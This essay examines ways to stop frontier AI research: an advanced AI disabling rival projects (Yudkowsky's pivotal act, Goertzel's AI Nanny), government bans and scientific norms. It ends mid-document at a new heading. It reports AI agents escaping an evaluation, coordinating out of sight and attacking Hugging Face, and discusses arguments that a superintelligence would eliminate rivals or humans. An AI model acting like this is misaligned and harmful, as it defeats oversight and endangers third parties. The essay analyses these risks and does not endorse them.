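# Stopping AI development by an advanced AI system, by government ban or by scientific norms

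## What it would take to stop AI research

Proposals to stop AI research aim to keep anyone from building AI systems more powerful than existing ones. They target frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Most supporters worry about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and doubt that humans could keep control of it. Opponents think a halt would do more harm than good. A separate, practical question is what could stop the work and keep it from starting again.

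People have suggested three ways to stop AI research. First, a developer far enough ahead of everyone else might use its existing AI system against rival projects, for instance by disabling their hardware. Second, governments could ban specified AI work, either nationally or internationally. Third, researchers could adopt a scientific norm against frontier AI work, just as scientists have sometimes agreed among themselves not to do certain experiments. Such a norm would rely on reputation, funding, hiring and publication instead of law.

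The three ways of stopping AI research differ in whose consent they need. An advanced AI system could act against rivals even if they object. A government ban needs the approval of legislatures and, to cover the world, agreements between states that distrust each other. A scientific norm needs researchers to accept it.

### What goes into AI progress

Progress in AI draws on four inputs: compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is the computing power used to train or run models, which in practice comes from specialized chips in data centers. Algorithms include a model's design and the procedure for training it. Data includes text, code and, increasingly, practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. The people are the researchers and engineers who improve the other three.

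A halt is hard to design mainly because compute, algorithms and data partly substitute for one another. If governments froze the world's stock of AI chips, researchers could still find methods that get more out of each chip, and companies could still collect or generate better data, so models would keep improving on the same hardware. A ban on new methods alone would also fail, because a company could train a larger model with known methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, concludes that a durable halt would have to address all three. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a draft treaty for such a halt, so he is not a neutral party, but the point about substitution does not depend on whether a halt is a good idea.

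Skilled people seem to be the easiest input to monitor because there are so few of them. Estimates that Scher cites range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer; he considers tens of thousands reasonable. But this may change as AI systems do more of the work. Claude models write more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic, their developer, merges into its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, and people still direct the work. If AI systems come to do most of the research, however, a project will need chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any experts. Laws could still restrict the chips, but a norm among researchers would have much less effect because so few researchers would be needed.

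### Training, running and the units

Training produces a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, as happens when someone types in a question and gets an answer. Most proposals for a halt forbid new training but let people keep using existing models. Under the draft treaty that Scher takes as his starting point, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving the models they have. But a model that can do AI research does it through inference, so a halt that ignored inference would not stop models from doing that research.

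The debate often uses two units. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and is used to measure quantities of AI chips. One H100 can perform up to roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training.

For scale, training GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. This is an outside estimate that William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, gave to Nautilus. If each chip were as fast as an H100 and ran at 40 percent of its peak, 100,000 of them would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in five months. Newer chips are faster, so the real total may well be higher.

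Research on algorithms can take far less compute. In a 2025 count that Scher reports, Peter Barnett found that about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP. On the same assumptions as before, eight H100s could do that much computation in under four days. It is about 1/500,000 of the estimate for Astra. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

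A training run is easy to notice, but the idea behind it may not be. The need for larger experiments, which are easier to notice, partly solves this problem. Many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, and researchers have to run larger experiments to find out which ones do. Nobody has publicly established how much the supply of compute limits research overall.

### Halting or slowing, and for whom

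Much of the current debate is about slowing AI development rather than stopping it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for smaller capability gains per unit of time so that safety work could keep up, and added that "Progress will still seem fast". In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe development is possible. He would instead have the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

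A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had its safety rules in place. A pause is meant to end, either on a set date or when some condition is met. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to limit how smart AI may become relative to people and to raise those limits as confidence in safety measures grows.

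A full halt on frontier training would be easier to verify than a slowdown, but misjudging a rival's compliance would be more dangerous. Under a slowdown, large training runs remain legal, so an inspector has to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones by what the resulting model can do or how long its developer waited. Under a halt, any large run is a violation. However, a country that complies with a halt would fall behind a cheating rival faster than it would under a slowdown, because its own frontier training would have stopped completely.

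A national halt is easier to enact than a worldwide one but covers less. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted a British bill to ban superintelligence and advised on the American one. In Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, he concedes that a national law leaves developers elsewhere free to build superintelligence, and both bills would require their governments to seek a treaty. The effect of a halt in the United States alone depends on how fast others could take over. Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, which suggests that an American halt would immediately remove a large part of the world's frontier effort. His colleague Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks the United States could pause alone for a time and that this might lead China to join. But the ten-year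 pause that Holliday and Fithian have studied assumes that both countries take part.

Company heads face the same problem on a smaller scale. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, according to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*.

If only the leading developers stopped, others could catch up to where they left off within about a year, with few new ideas. According to Freedom Bunker's account of his essay, Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Methods leak easily because they are often small pieces of knowledge. Scher also doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight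 model, and they cannot be recalled afterwards.

A rule against pushing the frontier limits how good the best model in the world can be, but the number of people who have a model nearly as good keeps growing. Whether a proposal deals with this depends on what it covers. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. That is about a fiftieth of the rough figure for Astra, so the bill would also apply to a company that only repeated the leaders' work at that scale.

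### The position in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. The American bill is in committee in both chambers. Sanders intends to revive his bill in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament have backed the ban, but the government has replied that it is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In a September poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). The poll followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. People who think the pace is too fast may not support a ban, and members of Congress have not settled on which of several milder proposals they would pass.

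The two governments that matter most have declined to slow development by regulation. In November, President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. Xi Jinping has called for AI to remain under human control, which does not rule out building it as fast as possible. After the two presidents met that same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

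### The four tasks

Stopping frontier AI development, whatever the method, requires finding the forbidden work, stopping it, preventing it from restarting, and continuing to do all three for as long as the danger lasts.

How hard it is to find banned AI research depends on who is hiding it. Scher considers a secret state project with its own data centers, an established company that the authorities already know, and academics or small groups with few resources. The company is the easiest to watch because it has a large staff and very large buildings. Small groups can escape notice, but he expects them to progress slowly unless they find an entirely new approach. He thinks data centers that inspectors don't know about are the hardest problem, because a state could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do the research.

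Once a project is detected, someone must still be able and willing to shut it down. A court can order a company to end a training run, but not a foreign army. Researchers who uphold a norm can refuse to hire or publish someone who violates it, but they can't shut down a data center. Fithian thinks that other states could slow a superpower that was openly determined to continue by cutting off its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it.

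A stopped project can restart because its chips still work, its staff remember what they learned, and copies of its models may remain on drives that nobody has found. Laws help prevent this mostly by making people unwilling to do the research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative and sensitive to how credible the enforcement is. If effort were proportional to the number of researchers, and there were 30,000 of them before the penalties, between 300 and 3,000 would continue. Whether that is few enough depends on how many chips they could get and how much of their work AI systems could do.

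Finally, a halt would have to last. Holliday and Fithian's plan runs for about ten years, Sanders's ban on superintelligence has no end date, and the coalition whose appeal Hunt describes wants a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same capability from fewer operations, so a fixed limit that catches dangerous training today will later miss some of it. The House bill would have the head of the new department adjust its threshold every year. Political support would also have to last through several changes of government, since a ten-year halt that began in January 2027 would span three American presidential elections.

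## How an advanced AI system could stop rival projects

A developer whose AI system was far more capable than anyone else's might use it to keep others from catching up. The result could be a singleton, which Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, but so could a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Any of them could solve problems that require everyone to cooperate, such as stopping AI development everywhere. A reliably enforced worldwide ban would therefore move the world some way toward a singleton, even if no AI system took part.

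Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use its technology to hold others back, especially in areas that mattered to its security. According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, he later coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a technological or other advantage large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. The holder would not have to use it for conquest. Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a frontrunner might use its time in the lead to arrange global coordination, and so permanently prevent the launch of AI that was more efficient but less desirable.

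He also warned that a bad singleton would have no other states to overtake or invade it, as a bad state does, and that its people would have nowhere else to go. With good enough surveillance, it might last forever. A more durable halt of this kind would therefore be harder to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would watch over humanity and hold back more powerful AI while researchers worked out how to build such AI safely. In his rough specification, the AI Nanny would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within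 200 years, a number that Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also discusses a version that would hold back superintelligence forever.

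Goertzel proposed the Nanny because he thought ordinary restraint would fail. He expected China and Russia to see an opportunity if the United States stopped developing AI. But he conceded that someone would have to install the Nanny. Either one party would do so without asking anyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do today. Governments that could cooperate that closely could probably also agree on a ban. Two of the Nanny's goals, holding back AI and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people oppose, would also conflict if that majority wanted faster AI progress.

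Researchers also dispute whether anyone could build a safe Nanny first. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that this would require solving most or all of the problems of building a safe superintelligence, according to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the proposal. Goertzel thought a Nanny would be much easier, because its goals would only have to stay fixed in a system that hardly changed, whereas a superintelligence would have to keep its goals while rewriting itself. He admitted that the difficulty depended on the design, and thought a fixed mandate would be fairly easy to give to an AI that chose its actions by consulting an explicit list of goals, but harder if the designers had a weak understanding of the AI's inner workings. He expected AI with explicit goals to come first. Today's frontier models are instead large networks whose behavior developers shape through training, without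 being able to read the models' goals from their parameters. By Goertzel's criterion, a Nanny now looks harder to build than it did in 2011.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do it too. If the leader builds only a weak, safe system, he argues, somebody less careful will build the dangerous one later. He thinks an agreement among the leading developers to hold back would only delay this unless hardware and software progress stopped completely everywhere. He concludes that while very few developers have AI this powerful, one of them has to carry out a pivotal act, meaning an action large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

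Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that do most AI training. He does not recommend this, because the system would have to send tiny machines through an open and very complicated environment to hunt down all the chips, and he thinks making an AI do that safely would be needlessly difficult. He calls the example a mild overestimate of the power that a pivotal act requires. He uses it to test whether a plan for safe AI could produce a system that is both safe and strong enough to shut down all the world's GPUs.

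He thinks most plans fail this test. A system that can do something on that scale can also kill everyone, so its design has to make it safe. Its builders also couldn't practice on the real task. Engineers can train a system on millions of attempts at a game, but other people would notice a failed attempt to destroy their chips, even if the failure did no further harm.

### Why destroying the chips once would not be enough

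If an AI system destroyed every GPU in the world, production would resume because the factories, designs and engineers would remain. If the system also destroyed the factories, companies could rebuild them over several years. In the meantime, people could train models more slowly on other kinds of processors, or design chips that the system failed to recognize as AI chips.

Better algorithms would shorten the delay further. Suppose 1 percent of the chips survived and nobody made more. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, the surviving chips could match the original stock in under seven years. Research might well slow down with so few chips. But by Peter Barnett's count, many new methods take only a handful of chips to develop, so 1 percent of the world's chips would be enough for much of this work.

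So the system or its operators would also have to prevent new chip production, which would take either lasting monitoring or political authority over chipmakers. Seth Herd, in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects AI progress to be gradual enough that the first system to attempt a pivotal act would have no chip-destroying machines. It would have to disrupt existing projects by more ordinary means and then keep up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. He thinks the attempt could fail or escalate into nuclear conflict.

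Hidden data centers make monitoring difficult. A more intelligent system could learn more from satellite images or purchase records, but it could not find a facility that had left no trace in the data available to it. Goertzel avoided the problem by giving his AI Nanny worldwide surveillance from the start. A company has no such surveillance and would have to get it from governments or take it.

The arrangement would last only if the AI guarding it stayed more capable than anything people built in secret. Goertzel's Nanny is not supposed to become much more intelligent, so a project that it missed could eventually overtake it. He answers that the Nanny would be like an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That may be right about projects the Nanny knows of, but it does not address a project that the Nanny never detects.

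The operators would also have to keep wanting a halt. A system that could stop all rivals would leave its owner free to go on building more powerful AI, and nobody else could stop them. If a developer carried out a pivotal act and then continued its own research, frontier AI development would continue with a single developer.

### By force, persuasion, purchase or competition

A developer that used force would have to stop every serious rival in a short time, including projects it didn't know about. Even with a 95 percent chance of stopping each of 20 rivals, the chance of stopping all of them would be only 36 percent if the outcomes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since what works on one project may work on similar ones, but a single well-protected project would still be enough to defeat the plan.

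The length of the delay depends on what the rival loses. A company that lost its models but kept its chips, data, code and staff could train new models. Replacing a model like GPT-6 Astra would probably take months, or less if a copy had survived somewhere. A company that lost its chips could keep its models and wait for new hardware. In both cases the attacking developer would have to repeat its attacks to keep the rival stopped. Its own government might arrest its staff and seize the system after the first attack, so a private developer would need that government's support or the means to resist it.

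Persuading governments would avoid most of this, because they already have police, courts and armies. An advanced AI might help by showing officials convincing evidence of danger, or by working out an agreement that left each country better off. Herd hopes the first people to speak with a superhuman AI will see how dangerous competition would be and declare a global moratorium. They would offer to share their AI's benefits so that other governments joined, and use the AI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible.

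Ben Walker, in *Superintelligent takeover*, describes a less generous version, in which a dominant country with a superintelligence persuades the others to give up their own AI, supposedly for the sake of global unity. He compares this to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The other countries would have good reason to distrust such advice, because it would come from their main competitor's system. The more persuasive they believed the system to be, the less they could take being persuaded as a sign that the advice was good. If the AI convinced them by manipulating them, the agreement might collapse when they found out.

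A developer could also try to buy what its rivals need. If 30,000 people could do frontier research, paying each a million dollars a year to do something else would cost $30 billion a year. A company with a very profitable AI might afford that. But the offer would attract newcomers, since anyone who could plausibly threaten to do frontier research could ask for the money. Buying up chips would similarly raise their price and give manufacturers a reason to make more. Buying rival companies requires willing sellers and approval from competition authorities, and the founders could then start new companies. The biggest obstacle is that a government won't sell an AI project it considers essential to national security.

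The remaining option is to offer a better product so cheaply that rival projects stop making money and investors leave. This would be legal in many cases, and Walker thinks the public has so far been fairly comfortable with digital monopolies. It would probably work best on companies that depend on outside investors. It would do little against a state, or against a company that pays for its AI out of other profits. Bostrom points out that a firm may give software away to raise demand for something else it sells, and that volunteers contribute to open-source software partly to show employers their skill. The strategy would also show people what advanced AI can do, and some of them would decide they needed their own.

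Buying rivals or undercutting their prices could still reduce their number. This would make the other options easier, because three projects are simpler to watch and negotiate with than 20. But neither method prevents a restart, so the leader would have to keep paying, or keep selling products at a loss, for as long as the danger lasted.

### Whether a weaker action could be enough

Yudkowsky denies that an AI could stop rival projects by means as mild as persuasion, purchases and low prices. If it could, nobody would need an AI able to destroy all the world's GPUs. He uses "pivotal weak act" to mean something a system too weak to be dangerous could do that would still prevent every other AI from destroying the world a year later, and he claims that no such act exists. He argues that if people could do it themselves, they would not have to wait for AI. If they can't, it is because capable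 opponents stand in the way, and overcoming them takes a system that can do things its operators could not have worked out. Weakness would not make such a system safe. He thinks using AI to improve public debate, for instance, would be pleasant but useless, since someone who ignored the debate could still build the dangerous system.

One weak point in this argument is its assumption that people have already done what they can do. Many things that are possible in principle cost too much or take too long in practice. A fairly modest AI might make some of them practical, including parts of the inspection work under a treaty, without having to outwit anybody. But governments would already have to have agreed to let inspectors in, so the AI could help a ban work but could not replace one. Yudkowsky's other evidence is that people have looked for a pivotal weak act and not found one. This is some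 evidence, but few people have looked, and his requirement that the act stop every other project is strict. An action that delayed most projects by a few years would not meet it, though many supporters of a pause would still welcome the delay.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, agrees that a weak act by a single party would not be enough. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) concludes that no single party should attempt the whole change, partly because a lab that planned to destroy other people's chips would frighten its rivals into racing it. He separates the outcome from the way people bring it about, using the example of an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of devices that physically shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world,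 but what Critch calls a pivotal process if many states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it. He doesn't predict that the process will succeed, but he considers it safer, since it would not change the whole world at once, and more practical, since no lab would have to hire people willing to attack other companies.

Yudkowsky objected in the first comment on the post. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused to take part. He wrote that he had chosen the GPU example to be frank about how frightening such things are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vaguer. Another commenter argued that any system able to recognize rogue AI could be hacked, because it would have to process large amounts of varied data with complicated software that people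 kept updating. A third asked what the system would do if it was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

These objections are strong against the immune system, which would be about as intrusive as anything Yudkowsky describes. They are weaker against the general idea of a process, because a country that had installed the equipment itself would have less reason to fight its use than one forced to accept it. But a process that depends on consent has the same problem as a treaty. A country with its own frontier AI project can refuse, and the others then have to let it continue or force it to stop.

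### Systems that would stop rivals without being asked

In all of these proposals, people decide that the AI should stop rival projects. Some writers argue that a superintelligence with goals of its own would stop them whether or not anyone wanted it to. The argument rests on instrumental goals, which an agent adopts because they help it achieve something else. A second superintelligence with different goals could compete with the first for resources or switch it off, so preventing the second from existing would help the first achieve almost any goal it might have.

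Rob Bensinger applies this reasoning to humans in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. He argues that because humans are potential threats and use resources, most goals that place no value on human welfare would favor killing everyone if there were an easy and reliable way to do it. A rival superintelligence would be a greater threat than humans are, so the case for removing it would be stronger. *Paths to singleton* similarly claims that an existing singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress new rivals. Walker notes that the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s to take over the world, and he attributes this to human considerations that might not restrain a dominant AI.

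An AI that removed competitors for its own ends would stop AI research, but hardly in a way that supporters of a halt want. People build rival AI systems, so the AI would have the same reason to take power away from people.

The argument fails if the system has no goals about the long-term future. An AI that cared only about its current task would gain nothing from preventing a rival that might appear next year. The system's goals could also rule out the methods needed to stop rivals, as Goertzel intended with the inhibition he proposed against acts that most people would oppose. The rival might also have the same goals. Bostrom notes that several AIs could be copies or slight variations of one design, in which case they might have little reason to fight.

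Goertzel rejected a related argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. He thought it applied only to systems competing with others of roughly equal strength, and that the Nanny would have no equals. But a system without equals still has a reason to prevent future rivals from emerging if they could interfere with its goals. Goertzel gave the Nanny a mandate to prevent technologies that would interfere with its work.

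An AI system might be unable to remove its rivals even if it wanted to. If several systems had similar capabilities, attacking one would be risky, and each might hold the others in check. Bostrom doubts that people could rely on such a balance, because the systems might share the same flaw or agree among themselves at the expense of humans. AIs that had reached such an agreement might also jointly keep newcomers out, which would still stop everyone else's research.

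Herd expects the first very advanced systems to follow their operators' orders. If he is right, such a system would suppress rival projects only if its operators told it to. He fears that more ethical operators would hesitate to risk mass destruction, and that someone who didn't mind the risk would act first.

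## How capable, and how far ahead, such a system would have to be

An AI system could stop all rival projects only under three conditions, whoever gave the order. It would have to be capable enough to act against well-protected projects anywhere in the world. It would need a long enough lead to finish before any rival had an equal system. And its operators would have to trust it with a task they could not rehearse. These conditions partly conflict, because every month the operators spend testing the system uses up a month of their lead.

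### Breaking into networks

Outsiders have probably measured the ability to break into computer networks better than any other ability the task would need. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks and has models attack them without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", represents a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded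 in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second network that no earlier model had solved.

Nobody was defending those networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", is harder. It has separate office, management and research systems, automated protection against attacks, and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took control of the research systems in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

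Zero Energy differs from a real frontier developer's network in important ways. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard Windows protections, and no security team was watching (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own. AISI considers its figures conservative because better tools or a larger budget could improve them.

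*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model's success rate in finding and exploiting software flaws is 100 percent, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its success rate at evading detection hardly changed, at 52 percent against 51, and it made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A developer trying to stop many rivals at once would need to avoid detection, because the first victim to notice could warn the others. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. But stopping every rival would require access to the best-protected systems too.

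### Longer campaigns

A campaign against every serious rival would last weeks or months, and current tests provide little evidence about tasks of that length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model should complete with a given probability. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. AISI's separate set of cyber tasks has only six that take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours.

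Both organizations have found rapid growth in the length of tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded that trend. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. If models could complete 16-hour tasks half the time in May 2026, and that length kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would reach 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in mid-2028. A 50 percent chance of success would still be a poor basis for attacking a nuclear power.

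METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR has found that models do worse on messier work. An average success rate can hide consistent failures. On tasks close to its horizon, the older GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If a campaign included one task that the AI consistently failed, trying again would not help. None of these tests involves physical equipment, so they provide no evidence that an AI could find and destroy chips in buildings it cannot reach through a network.

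### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, METR's explanation was that the agents had an impossible task and were looking for a way out.

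The attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A developer that had ordered such an attack would not have wanted to contain the agents, so someone else would have had to stop them.

The incident shows that hundreds of agents can work together for days against a real target, but it is weak evidence that they could stop a rival from developing AI. The agents weren't trying to disable Hugging Face or keep it from recovering, and they attacked one company rather than every frontier developer at once. They also acted without authorization, which is a reason to doubt that operators could control a much larger campaign.

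### How long the lead would last

American developers have only a short lead over China, and almost none over one another. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Among American models, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's capability index gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable scores higher on software engineering. A single company could therefore hardly count on being far ahead of everyone. A government that controlled all the American developers would have the seven-month lead over China, if nobody stole or leaked the models.

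Open-weight models are about as close on cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performs about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matches a model almost seven months older. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and it may have widened since the large jumps in closed models during 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from July, significantly below the latest frontier models. Still, Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027.

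Even a few months can make a large difference on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about ten weeks after METR published its evaluation of Sol in late June, never failed it. A leader whose system had just passed such a threshold might break into networks that no rival's AI could defend. But rivals would pass it too some months later, and until then their security staff could disconnect important systems or repair the flaws.

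Seven months is a short time for the physical work that a lasting halt would need. Finke cites Epoch AI data showing that developers have built one frontier data center in about four months, while the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A rival that began building on the day of an attack might therefore have a new facility before the leader's seven months were over. The leader would need inspectors or surveillance in place by then. If it had to inspect 300 data centers and chip factories, and each inspection took one team two weeks, a team could visit about 15 sites in seven months. The leader would therefore need 20 teams, along with permission to enter every site or enough force to enter without it. AI could speed up the reading of records, but it would help less with travel or with sites that refuse entry.

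The attack could extend the lead if it destroyed chip factories, which take much longer to replace than models. Whether a developer needs a long lead depends partly on how easy attack is compared with defense. Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* quotes Eli Tyre's distinction between weapons that favor the attacker and weapons that favor the more intelligent side. If weapons favor the attacker, a small lead might be enough for a first strike, but a slightly weaker rival could strike back. If they favor the more intelligent side, the leader is safer from retaliation but needs a much larger advantage.

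Herd fears that stopping rivals would be hard and also that the first party to attack would win. One commenter thought these fears contradicted each other, because rivals who weren't stopped could build a new system and displace the winner. Herd replied that a successful attack could still be bloody, and he expects more ethical operators to hesitate for that reason. If they did, they could start with enough capability and a large enough lead, but lose the lead before acting.

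### If AI suddenly speeds up research

The lead would matter much more if AI systems took over research and made it far faster. Suppose a rival is seven months behind when the leader's research becomes ten times as fast. Over the next seven months, the leader would make as much progress as it previously made in 70. Even if the rival then got the same speedup, it would still be seven months behind unless it could copy the leader's methods, and that gap would now equal almost six years of progress at the old pace.

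Such a jump could give the leader the capability and the advantage over rivals that it needed. It would not speed up construction or inspection by the same factor, although a much better system might find ways to disable rivals with less physical work. It would also leave the operators only a few months to understand a system far more capable than any they had studied.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of acceleration has begun. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber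 tasks also fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. But a model can be better at research tasks without speeding up the whole research process much, particularly if experiments have to wait for chips.

The best evidence against a sudden jump comes from work inside the companies. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. From June to October 2026, the length of internal research task that OpenAI's models could complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly than the forecasts he examined. He used little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Task length is also an incomplete measure, because a company could speed up research by having AI do many short tasks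 at once.

The long-run data do not show runaway growth either. If each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner, time horizons might follow a hyperbolic curve, which rises without limit as it nears a fixed date. METR found that steady exponential growth fit the data much better for models released from 2019 to early 2025. That analysis is too old to rule out a change in 2026, and AISI could not tell in May whether the latest models were on a new, faster trend. On present evidence, progress is fast, but a developer could not count on a sudden jump that would put it years ahead.

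### Whether operators could trust it

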